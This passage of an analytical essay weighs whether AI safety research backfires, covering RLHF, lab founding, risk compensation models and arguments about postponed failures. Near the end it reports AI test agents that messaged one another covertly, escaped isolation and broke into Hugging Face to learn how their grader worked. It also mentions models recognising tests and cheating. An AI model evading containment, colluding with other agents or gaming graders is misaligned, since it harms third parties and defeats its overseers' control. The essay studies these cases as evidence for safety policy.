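The value of a month also depends on when it is lost. In the baseline of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, AI takes 18 months to go from automating programmers' work to surpassing human scientists in every field. Losing two weeks from that period would remove nearly 3% of the time available to study the most dangerous systems. Christiano argues that a week lost in 2018 mattered much less, because few people were working to reduce AI risk then and most useful safety work will happen when dangerous systems are closer.

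But an early acceleration can have lasting effects. Habryka worried most that ChatGPT would bring more companies into the race and make regulation harder, which could also speed up the later, more dangerous period. Another commenter thought that large companies might welcome regulation that burdened their smaller rivals, and that sudden advances might increase public support for regulation. The formula can include a faster late period in T, but it would need a separate term for regulation becoming harder or easier.

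If someone else would have invented the method a year later, both the benefit and the harm are smaller, though not necessarily by the same proportion. For example, if dangerous systems are still ten years away, using a safety method a year early may add little protection, while a capabilities race that begins a year early could continue for all ten years.

### The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

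Safety concerns may have sped up AI more by helping to create companies than through any research result. Christiano thought there was a stronger case that safety-minded people caused harm by helping to train large language models, especially GPT-3, than by working on RLHF. Most of the field had been slow to spend money on larger models, and OpenAI showed that doing so worked. Because this advance in capabilities was deliberate, it is not strictly a capabilities externality, but an estimate of the effects of concern about AI safety should still include it.

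Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligent AI, helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, according to Alton's *The end is nigh*. The same work reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) names the funder as the investor Peter Thiel. It also reports that Yudkowsky inspired a co-founder of DeepMind and had originally wanted to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI.

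According to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Windows Central, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis planned to build advanced AI first and use the lead to make it safe. In his account, Elon Musk, Altman and Ilya Sutskever did not trust Hassabis with that much power, so they started OpenAI, and some of its staff later left to form Anthropic. If this is right, concern about who would control AI led to two more companies competing with DeepMind.

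To estimate the acceleration, we need to know what would have happened without these concerns. In a Bloomberg interview quoted by Fortune (2025), Altman said it was hard to exaggerate how far outside the mainstream the idea of human-level AI was in 2014, and that people were afraid to talk to someone who wanted to build it. If so few people were willing to try, the ones motivated by safety could have made a large difference. However, founders have reasons to describe their ideas as having been unpopular, and even if someone was important to a decision, others might soon have made it without them.

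Other evidence suggests that progress would have been fast without them. Sutskever had already helped create AlexNet, an image recognition program that far outperformed its rivals in 2012 and drew many companies into the field. Google researchers with no particular connection to alignment later invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its competitors. Someone would probably still have trained very large language models as computing power became cheaper, though perhaps some years later.

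A small chance of a large effect could outweigh the RLHF estimate. If there is a 20% chance that, without safety concerns, nobody would have founded similar companies and AI would now be two years behind where it is, the expected acceleration is 0.2 × 24 = 4.8 months, or about 21 weeks. Habryka's estimate for ChatGPT is 8 to 16 weeks. Adding these figures would count ChatGPT's effect twice, because ChatGPT is one of the ways OpenAI sped up progress.

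The acceleration doesn't settle whether founding these companies backfired. They have also funded a great deal of safety research, and Anthropic cites the need to study the most advanced systems as a major reason it exists. Without them, less cautious companies might have led the field, and progress might have been slower but riskier at each stage. We would need estimates of both effects, which the history of the companies' founding doesn't provide.

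### Interpretability, evaluations and automated research

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, seems to speed up capabilities less than RLHF does, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. In the discussion with Christiano, the defender of Hendrycks and Mazeika's approach could not name a leading model that had become more accurate because of interpretability research. Another participant expected the research to inspire better model designs and pointed to a 2022 paper as an early sign. Developers don't always explain where their ideas came from, so the lack of known examples is only weak evidence that interpretability research hasn't improved capabilities.

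Evaluations can speed up capabilities because developers work toward whatever researchers measure. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was meant partly to help researchers study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It has since become a standard way to measure how advanced a model is. Ren and colleagues found that GPQA scores correlated at 0.78 with general capability, and Wang and colleagues used the benchmark to measure models' knowledge. GPQA may have helped developers improve their models, but they had other difficult tests, so it could have had very little effect on the pace of progress.

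AI systems that do alignment research could have much larger effects on capabilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, argues that if AI speeds up its own development, safety work will also need AI assistance to keep up. But a system that can design experiments and write code for a safety team can usually do the same for a capabilities team. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure.

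Suppose a new research assistant doubles the speed of capabilities research but makes safety research only 50% faster. AI systems then spend half as long at each level of capability, so safety researchers complete 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% as much work before the next systems arrive as they would have without the assistant. If it instead made safety research three times as fast, they would complete 150% as much as without it.

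A company could limit the loss by giving the assistant to its safety team first, or by reserving more computing power for safety. In the baseline of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a company uses 50% of its computing power for capabilities research and 5% for safety research. Moving another 5% of the total from capabilities to safety would double the computing power for safety and, under the model's assumptions, slow capabilities research by only about 5%.

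Successful alignment research might also speed up AI progress by removing an obstacle to it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that difficulties with alignment could hold back capabilities, because companies can't make good use of systems they don't control. A method that made AI systems trustworthy as researchers would let companies delegate more work to them. This could bring great benefits, but it could be seriously dangerous if the systems only appeared trustworthy.

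## How developers respond when systems seem safer

Safety research can increase risk even when it adds nothing to capabilities, because developers may take more risk with a system that has become safer. Economists call this response risk compensation. For example, RLHF makes a model more reliable, so a company may release a more powerful model than it otherwise would have. The "dangerous valley" that Guest and colleagues describe is one possible result. Most measurements of risk compensation come from road safety and public health.

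### Evidence from drivers, patients and pedestrians

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman claimed that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the required devices. Peltzman argued that these studies left out the safety features people would have bought anyway and how drivers respond to safer cars, and that these two effects canceled nearly all the benefit. The rules seemed to have saved some people inside cars while causing more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents.

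An offset can cancel part of a safety benefit, all of it, or more than all of it. Suppose a device prevents 20% of the deaths in crashes. If drivers then have 10% more crashes, deaths still fall by 12% (0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88). A 25% rise in crashes would cancel the benefit, and a 40% rise would make the device backfire, increasing deaths by 12%.

Most later studies of American roads found smaller offsets than Peltzman did. In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) found some offset, but the direct benefit of the safety devices was much larger. In *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, Garbacz (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no offset. In *Buckle up or slow down?*, Chirinko and Harper (1993) concluded that the offset was large enough to matter, although their estimate was imprecise.

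Seat belt laws provide better evidence because states introduced them at different times. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that belts saved lives, though fewer than the official estimate, and saw no significant sign that drivers compensated by taking more risks. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended the data to 2019 and found that where police could stop drivers just for not wearing a belt, the laws reduced deaths of vehicle occupants by 5% to 9%. If belts had made drivers careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died, but most of the analyses showed no such increase. A few did, including three of the four that gave more weight to states with larger populations.

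*An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) reached a conclusion closer to Peltzman's. The researchers studied 1,307 drivers in Washington State, including 271 who switched to a car with an airbag and 270 who switched to one with antilock brakes. Neither device had a significant effect on the chance or severity of an accident, which suggested to them that drivers had used the extra safety to travel faster. But they had no data on speed, and only 32 of the accidents involved even a possible injury. Engineers expected airbags to prevent about 20% of injuries, and an effect of that size would be hard to detect in so few accidents.

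Car racing shows clearer signs of compensation. Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) describes research by Sobel and Nesbit, who compared the same drivers on the same tracks and concluded that safer cars reduce injuries but increase accidents. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that a major safety rule led to more accidents on the track and more danger for spectators and pit crews.

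Health researchers have mostly found little risk compensation. *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* (2020) summarizes reviews of helmets for cycling and skiing, circumcision and drugs to prevent HIV, and vaccination against HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer. None of the reviews showed that people took more risks as a result. Non-randomized studies reported compensation more often than randomized trials did, which suggests that some of the reported effects came from differences between the people compared.

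People can respond to a safety measure by taking more risk without cancelling its benefit. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023) reports on more than 4,500 encounters in Paris in which a stranger asked a pedestrian for directions. Pedestrians stood about 1 to 4 centimeters closer when the stranger wore a mask. The researchers calculated that even in an extreme case, where a mask only halves the chance of infection and people stand 15 centimeters closer, the shorter distance would not cancel the mask's protection.

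Full offset therefore seems uncommon in these fields. Some studies may have missed part of the response, since drivers can take years to notice that cars have become safer. Applying the results to AI companies is also risky, because a company may gain billions of dollars from a more powerful model, while a pedestrian gains almost nothing by standing closer to a stranger. Most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe also don't work at the company.

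### Trammell's model

The economist Philip Trammell uses a simple model to show how a developer's response could more than offset safety work, even if the developer is rational and knows the risks. People outside a company first do an amount of safety work, S. The company then chooses its level of capabilities, C, which covers both how powerful its AI is and how widely people use it. C = 0 is the most capable AI that carries no risk of existential catastrophe, and each extra unit of C benefits the company by one unit.

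The chance of survival, meaning that no catastrophe occurs, is e^(−C/S). It falls as capabilities rise and increases with safety work. The company's payoff is zero in a catastrophe and C + k otherwise, where k is how much better the company considers life without risky AI than a catastrophe. The company's best choice follows in four steps:

1. Its expected payoff is the chance of survival multiplied by the payoff if all goes well, or e^(−C/S) × (C + k).
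2. The slope of this expression, which is how fast the expected payoff rises as C increases, is e^(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S].
3. The expected payoff is highest where the slope is zero, so C + k = S, which gives C = S − k. If S is less than k, the company chooses C = 0.
4. Putting this choice back into the survival formula gives a survival chance of e^(−(1 − k/S)).

If k is above zero, more safety work makes k/S smaller and so lowers the chance of survival. The table shows the results for k = 1.

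| Safety work (S) | Capabilities chosen (C) | Chance of survival | Payoff if all goes well | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 2 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 4 | 1.89 |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 8 | 3.33 |

When safety work doubles from 2 to 4, the company could keep C at 1, which would raise its chance of survival from 61% to 78% and its expected payoff from 1.21 to 1.56. It does better by raising C to 3. Its chance of survival then falls to 47%, lower than before the extra safety work, but its payoff if all goes well doubles from 2 to 4, so its expected payoff rises to 1.89.

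Trammell compares safety work to a discount on capabilities. Doubling safety work lets a company double its capabilities at the same risk. In this example, the company wants to more than double them, so it accepts more risk, just as someone may spend more on carrots and buy fewer potatoes after the price of carrots falls.

The company's response may leave the public worse off. Someone who also values life without risky AI at 1, but gets only a tenth of the company's benefit from each unit of capabilities, has an expected payoff of 0.61 × 1.1 = 0.67 before the extra safety work and 0.47 × 1.3 = 0.61 after it. They would have gained if the company had kept C at 1, but they lose because it increases C.

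The result depends on k, which reflects how the company compares life without risky AI to a catastrophe. If the company considers them equally bad, k is zero and the chance of survival stays at 37% however much safety work people do. If it considers life without risky AI worse, k is negative and safety work raises the chance of survival. Trammell thinks a positive k is more typical, meaning the company prefers life without risky AI to a catastrophe.

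The size of the backfire also depends on the survival formula, which Trammell chose for its simplicity. He also discusses 1 − C²/S, under which small increases in C above 0 are almost harmless. With this formula and k = 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 lowers the chance of survival only from 85% to 81%. Because this effect is so much smaller, the drop from 61% to 47% should not be used as an estimate for real AI companies.

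### Whether companies are holding back

In the basic model, the company can always build something more powerful and would do so if it were safer. Real companies have limited money, computing power and knowledge. Suppose the company can reach at most C = 0.5, although it would choose C = 1 if it could. Doubling S from 2 to 4 then raises the chance of survival from 78% to 88%, because the company cannot respond by taking more risk.

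With a higher limit, safety work can do harm at first and good later. If C can't go above 3, the company reaches the limit when S is 4, and its chance of survival is 47%. More safety work then raises that chance, but it doesn't get back above 61% until S passes 6. Trammell gives aviation as an example. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and fewer people would die in crashes. Early safety improvements made flying popular enough to increase the number of crashes, while later ones made each flight much safer without making pilots much more reckless.

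When Trammell presented the model in 2024, one commenter objected that AI developers were not showing "meaningful restraint", and perhaps never would. If developers are already going as fast as they can, making their systems safer won't speed them up. Trammell largely agreed about the present but expected restraint to increase once AI could bring enormous benefits and pose large risks. Companies would then have more to gain from going ahead, but also more reason to wait until they could do so safely.

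Developers have shown more restraint in 2026. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

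These decisions weaken the objection, since a method that fixed GPT-6.1 Astra's faults could have allowed an earlier release. But the pause lasted only eleven days, and OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He may want such a law because he thinks the industry is moving faster than is wise. That would suggest that developers' restraint is weak, though the law itself would increase it.

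The evidence suggests that the leading companies could now respond to safer-seeming systems by taking more risk, mainly by releasing them earlier. It doesn't show that these companies are currently holding back nearly enough for that added risk to fully offset the benefits of safety work.

### How quickly companies respond and what they believe

Compensation also requires the company to respond to the improvement. If it has already released a system with C = 1 when safety work doubles, the chance of survival is 78% until it releases something more powerful. Drivers can take years to respond to a safety improvement. AI companies often release new models within months, so the benefit may be brief unless safety work stays ahead of them. The delay also makes compensation hard to measure, because a researcher who sees no change in the month after publishing a safety method may have stopped looking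 too soon.

A company can respond only to the safety work it knows about, and it may misjudge how well that work succeeded. The table uses the same formulas with k = 1, but the company may be wrong about S.

| Actual safety work | What the company believes | Capabilities chosen | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 78% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 22% |

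Safety work helps most when the company doesn't notice it, but secrecy is rarely practical because companies have to know about a training method to use it. Trammell suggests work that improves the safety of systems companies already plan to release, but not of more powerful systems. Suppose a new method doubles S only for systems with C of 1 or less. The company then keeps C at 1 because its expected payoff there is 1.56, compared with less than 1.21 for anything more powerful. The chance of survival rises from 61% to 78%, even though the company knows about the method.

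Evaluations can help by correcting a company's beliefs. In the last row of the table, the company overestimates its safety. An accurate evaluation would lead it to reduce C from 3 to 1, raising the chance of survival from 22% to 61%. The commenter who doubted that companies were holding back also argued that much technical safety research has this effect, because it helps developers agree on how large the risks are. If they disagree, the most optimistic one may go ahead while the others wait.

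### What changes when developers compete

Competition gives a company another reason to trade added safety for performance. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) uses a model in which each company chooses how much risk to accept in order to outperform its rivals. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, describes a breakthrough that lets every company make its systems safer with little loss of performance. Each company could keep its performance the same and run less risk. But a rival might then use the breakthrough to build a more powerful system and win the market, so each company takes on more risk, which can cancel the entire safety benefit of the breakthrough.

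Racing drivers are in a similar position, since a little more speed can win a race. This may be why compensation seems larger in NASCAR than on ordinary roads.

However, competition can push companies to a "performance boundary", where further gains are too expensive to pursue. A company at this boundary can't easily take more risk, so safety improvements make its systems safer. Companies that care least about safety are the most likely to be there. Safety research may therefore do more good at a reckless company than at a moderately cautious one, which still has room to speed up. In the model, small safety improvements may achieve nothing until they add up to enough to bring companies to the boundary.

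Modeling Cooperation considers full cancellation possible but a net increase in risk very unlikely. Risk would rise only if the safety improvement worked at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule decided which company wins. Trammell's model produces a backfire more easily, partly because it also assumes that the same safety work helps no matter how powerful the system is. If a method becomes less effective as models become stronger, companies have less reason to respond by building stronger ones.

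Choosing which company to help is also difficult. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) modeled developers that divide their spending between safety and performance, and calculated the Nash equilibria, in which no developer can gain by changing only its own choices. Subsidizing more safety-conscious developers did not reliably make the outcome safer if they cared only slightly more about safety than their rivals did.

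### Solving the problems that leaders can see

*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Wei Dai, 2025) argues that safety work can backfire by removing a reason to delay deployment. Company leaders and policymakers can understand legible problems, and probably won't allow a system to be deployed until these seem solved. But leaders may deploy a system without realizing that illegible problems remain. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to work on the illegible ones. One problem Wei Dai has tried to make more legible is the danger that AI systems that are bad at philosophy will make disastrous philosophical mistakes.

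The argument's weakest premise is that leaders would wait. A commenter pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* also suggests little willingness to wait, predicting that companies will run something like a 10% or 20% risk of an AI takeover each year.

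A hypothetical example shows why this premise matters. A visible problem has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody solves it, and a hidden problem has a 20% chance. Without one team's work, the visible problem would take three years to solve, and other researchers would reduce the hidden risk to 14% in that time. If the team solves the visible problem immediately, leaders deploy the system at once.

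| What leaders would do without the team's work | Risk without it | Risk with it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait three years for a solution | 14% | 20% |
| Deploy immediately | 28% | 20% |

The 28% is the chance that at least one problem causes a catastrophe (1 − 0.9 × 0.8). The team's work does harm if leaders would have waited without it, and good otherwise. It raises the expected risk only if the chance that they would have waited is above 57%.

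OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a visible fault can delay a release. But the company released a newer model the following month, which left researchers little time to work on hidden problems. The argument would be stronger if a visible problem held up deployment for years.

Others doubted that researchers can cleanly separate visible problems from hidden ones. Wei Dai acknowledges that Christiano's defense of RLHF implies researchers may need to solve visible problems before they can make progress on hidden ones. The commenter who mentioned the Pentagon contract also suggested that the most important problems may tend to be the most visible. If so, following the argument would draw researchers away from urgent work. Wei Dai recommends making hidden problems visible, which is almost as good as solving them if leaders really would wait.

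### Standards that only cautious companies adopt

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that safety research can help reckless companies get ahead. Researchers keep showing that companies need further safeguards, but no law requires them, so only cautious companies adopt them and slow down. Better models attract more investment and help develop the next generation, so the reckless companies' lead grows. Eventually, the most powerful AI belongs to a more dangerous company than it would have if researchers had never proposed the safeguards.

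The post's author thinks the weakest premise is that higher safety standards slow a company down. OpenAI's statement about its releases supports this premise, since stricter requirements delayed them. But skipping precautions can also cause delays. OpenAI's September pause followed a failure to keep a model fully isolated, and a company that had contained its models better might have kept working. Cautious companies may also attract business customers that want to avoid data leaks. Some safety research makes testing cheaper, which would let a cautious company move faster without lowering its standards.

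Even if the premise is true, safeguards backfire only if the slowdown is large enough to outweigh their benefit. Suppose a cautious and a reckless company each have an even chance of building the most powerful AI, with a 10% risk of catastrophe if the cautious one does and 20% if the reckless one does. The overall risk is 15%. New safeguards reduce the cautious company's risk to 4% but make it less likely to win. The overall risk rises only if the cautious company's chance of winning falls from 50% to below about 31%, because 0.31 × 4% + 0.69 × 20% is about 15%.

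A fall that large is possible if a small lead keeps growing, as the argument assumes, but less likely if companies quickly copy one another's advances. A law requiring the same safeguards at both companies would avoid most of the problem, so the author wants more spending on policy work, preferably without cutting research.

### False reassurance

A safety team can also make a company's systems seem safer than they are. In an October 2025 interview excerpted in *Quotes*, Karnofsky offers the example of alignment research that works but gives people "a false sense of security", so they overestimate how close the problem is to being solved and move on to other things.

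In Trammell's model, a company that believes S is 4 when it is really 2 chooses C = 3 and has only a 22% chance of survival. Its expected payoff is 0.89, less than the 1 it would get by building no risky AI. A company that understood this would want accurate information about its safety, even if it cared only about its own payoff.

However, Redwood Research argues that a company pressed to act by regulators, the public or poorly informed staff will choose whatever satisfies them at the lowest cost, which may do little for safety. Critics of AI companies similarly complain that safety teams help the companies recruit idealistic engineers and avoid stricter rules. Defenders reply that safety researchers inside a company can influence their colleagues, keep a record of concerns and become whistleblowers.

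The weakest premise is that safety teams raise perceived safety more than actual safety. This can happen when a team relies on tests that its models recognize as tests, as in peralice's small experiment on cheating. But safety teams also find faults that make a system seem less safe. OpenAI found such faults when it tested GPT-6.1 Astra, and it postponed the release.

Whether a safety team creates false reassurance depends partly on its job and on who hears its results. A team that mainly develops fixes and reports improved scores to executives is likely to make them more confident, whether or not the fixes work. One that mainly looks for faults and can publish what it finds is more likely to make them cautious. A company could check for overconfidence by asking executives to predict how often a model will misbehave in a new set of realistic tests and comparing their predictions with the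 results. If they expect 1% and the model misbehaves in 5% of the tests, the company has reason to reconsider any release decision based on the lower figure.

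## Whether preventing small failures leads to larger ones

Safety work could also backfire by only postponing a failure, even if it makes no one more reckless. If AI systems become more powerful in the meantime, the failure will do more damage when it comes. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, turn this worry into a formal argument against some kinds of safety work. They present it as a philosophical puzzle, in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a conclusion that is hard to believe.

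### The Armageddon argument

Their example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up when she asks a bystander for chalk, which would improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not stop her from falling, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a probable death. The argument about AI has four premises:

1. AI will have a safety failure sooner or later.
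2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety work raises the level of power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

If all four are true, we shouldn't do the safety work. Cappelen and colleagues don't extend this to safety measures in general. Sterilizing surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous over time. They suggest defining an AI failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, although they think other definitions would also work. Under this definition, even an early failure would be a disaster.

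Suppose a company plans three generations of AI. A failure would do 1 unit of harm in the first generation, 10 in the second and 100 in the third, and any failure ends the program. If each generation has a 20% chance of failing, the expected harm is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 10 + 0.8² × 0.2 × 100 = 14.6 units. Safety work that halves the chance to 10% reduces the expected harm to 9.1 units. A failure that does happen is slightly more likely to be in the third generation (30% instead of 26%), but the work is still worthwhile because failures are much rarer.

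Now add a fourth generation in which a failure would do 1,000 units of harm.

| Fourth generation's chance of failing | Expected harm without the safety work | Expected harm with it |
|---|---|---|
| No fourth generation | 14.6 | 9.1 |
| 100% either way | 526.6 | 738.1 |
| 100% without the work, 50% with it | 526.6 | 373.6 |
| 5% either way | 40.2 | 45.6 |

If the fourth generation is certain to fail, the safety work backfires, because it raises the chance of reaching that generation from 51% to 73%. The work helps overall only if it also reduces the fourth generation's chance of failing to below about 71%, which is impossible if that failure is inevitable. The work can also backfire when the final failure is unlikely, if it prevents only the smaller failures, as the last row shows.

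The example also assumes that any failure ends the program. If the company carried on after every failure, it would always reach the fourth generation, and the safety work would reduce the expected harm from about 1,022 units to 1,011. But because the last failure is so large, the safety work increases the expected harm if each earlier failure has more than about a 4% chance of stopping development for good.

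### Optimism, mitigation and holism

Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies. Optimists reject the first premise. For their reply to work, safety has to improve faster than the danger grows. Making disasters rarer isn't enough, because the argument's concern is a longer wait for the next disaster.

People can remain fallible forever without a failure becoming certain, if their chance of failing falls fast enough from one generation to the next. If every generation has a 10% chance of failing, the chance of getting through 50 generations without a failure is only about 0.5%. If the chance starts at 10% and halves with each generation, the chance of never having a failure stays above 81%, however many generations there are.

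Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so quickly. All safety measures rely at some point on fallible people or devices. Near-perfect safety takes great precision, while almost any careless use of a powerful system can do damage. More powerful AI could help with safety, but even if its protective and harmful abilities were evenly matched on average, the balance would fluctuate. One bad period might be enough for a disaster. These are reasons to expect that improving safety will be difficult, but they don't establish how fast the chance of failure will fall.

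*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises the more specific problem that different safety techniques may fail for the same reasons. Suppose a company uses three safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, only 0.1% of dangerous actions get past all three. If they all miss the same actions, 10% get past, and the second and third safeguards add nothing. Researchers can test this part of the dispute by measuring how often different safeguards miss the same actions.

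Supporters of mitigation reject the second premise and try to limit the damage from a failure, as a safety net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that mitigation faces the same obstacles as prevention and may also change when failures happen. In the example above, a failure certain to come in the second generation does 10 units of harm. A failure equally likely to come in the first or the third does 50.5 units on average, although its average timing is the same.

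But they accept that fixing handles to the cliff could be a great idea, even if the climber ends up falling from higher up, because the handles would make her less likely to fall and would also let her slow herself if she did. Some AI safety work resembles the handles. For example, a system that detects a misbehaving agent and shuts it down can prevent some failures and limit others.

Holists accept that safety work makes the first failure worse but argue that everything that happens afterward should count too. Cappelen and colleagues describe this as a challenge to the third premise, though it fits the second better, since that premise connects the first failure with how the world turns out overall. One holist reply is that the benefits of AI outweigh even a final catastrophe, but Cappelen and colleagues consider this too speculative to rely on. Another is that people learn more from a serious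 failure than from a minor one. Cappelen and colleagues respond that the same argument applies again to every later climb, but they admit in a footnote that they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks a bad enough failure would end climbing for good.

The best holist reply uses the example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. You can save only the village. If you do, the first successful attack will be the larger one on the town, but you should obviously still save the village. Cappelen and colleagues object that an AI catastrophe, unlike the later attacks, is not certain, and that a smaller disaster might lead people to prevent a larger one. This objection weakens their case, because if people can prevent the catastrophe, safety work may be how they do it. Cappelen and colleagues agree that the overall effect is complicated in such cases.

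In a LessWrong discussion of *AI Safety*, someone who had skimmed the paper objected that the main safety measure people argue for is pausing or halting AI development. A pause stops AI from becoming more powerful, so the third premise doesn't apply to it. This objection limits the argument to safety work that allows development to continue, but doesn't refute it, and the paper mentions a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence.

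### Safety effort as a thermostat

In a related argument from 2026, safety effort works like a thermostat. Visible failures make companies, governments and the public more concerned, so they put more effort into safety. The extra effort reduces visible failures, so concern fades and effort falls again. On this view, outside funding for work that prevents visible failures mostly replaces work that companies would have done after the next embarrassing incident.

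Suppose AI companies would have 100 failures a year with no safety effort, and each unit of effort prevents one. The companies make 4 units of effort for every failure that people see, so they settle at 80 units of effort and 20 failures. A charity then funds another 10 units a year.

| Charity's work | Companies' effort | Failures people see | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 20 |
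| Prevents 10 failures | 72 | 18 | 18 |
| Hides 10 failures | 72 | 18 | 28 |

If the companies didn't react, preventing 10 failures would halve the total. But they cut their own effort by 8 units, so the total falls by only 2. This reaction cancels most of the benefit but can't make real prevention harmful. Masking failures is harmful, because the companies cut their effort while the faults remain.

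For real prevention to backfire, a large visible failure would have to achieve something that steady effort can't, such as an international treaty. This version of the argument has several assumptions:

- People respond mainly to failures they can see, not to warnings about hidden danger.
- Large but limited failures will happen before any AI system is able to take over. After that point, the next failure could be the takeover itself.
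- The response will be useful and will last long enough to matter.
- The work that prevents visible failures does little to prevent a takeover.

Someone who accepts all of these claims would prefer to fund work that doesn't prevent visible failures, such as developing ways to verify a treaty or alignment methods for much more advanced systems. They might also want companies to hold back some control measures until their systems are dangerous enough to need them.

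The last of these recommendations is the most troubling, because the people harmed by a tolerated failure never agreed to it, and nobody can guarantee that the failure will stay small. The response to the failure could also make things worse. Suppose an incident has a 20% chance of leading to laws that lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and a 10% chance of making companies so secretive that the risk rises by 2 points. The expected effects cancel out, so the incident would harm its victims without reducing the expected risk of catastrophe.

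People can also learn about failures without letting them do harm. According to *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), safety-critical fields stay safe by preserving ways to report errors, challenge them and learn from them, rather than by eliminating mistakes. In the thermostat example, suppose the charity publicized 10 near misses a year that would otherwise have stayed secret. If people reacted to these as strongly as to real failures, the companies would raise their effort to 88 units and failures would fall from 20 to 12. But people may care much less about near misses.

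### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. The company uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company did not apply all the safeguards it uses in its products, and relied on an isolated environment to contain the AI agents. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

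Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack on Hugging Face with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They had worked out how to cheat but believed that the automatic grader would reject their answers, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grading worked, even though they recognized that this was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI's grader did not make the check they were worried about, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

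The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI systems to analyze the records. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or how the behavior arose in training. Their findings are good evidence of what the agents did but can't establish what would have prevented it.

The attack did limited harm. The agents downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face found that they had also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). In ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face chief executive Clement Delangue describes asking OpenAI for details of the attack and for $100 million worth of computing power to build defenses.

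This looks like a paradoxical effect, since a test meant to help prevent AI cyberattacks led to one. But a similar attack might have happened even if OpenAI had never run the test. In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs had already reached the internet without permission and used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials.

OpenAI could also have removed much of the test's risk while keeping most of the information it provided. OpenAI found that its existing system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had turned it on for these tests. Monitoring doesn't prevent a test from measuring what a model can do. Better tasks would probably have helped too. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

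### Earlier warnings at OpenAI

The months before the attack offer useful evidence on whether small failures lead people to prevent large ones. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using a shared software store to communicate and probe the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

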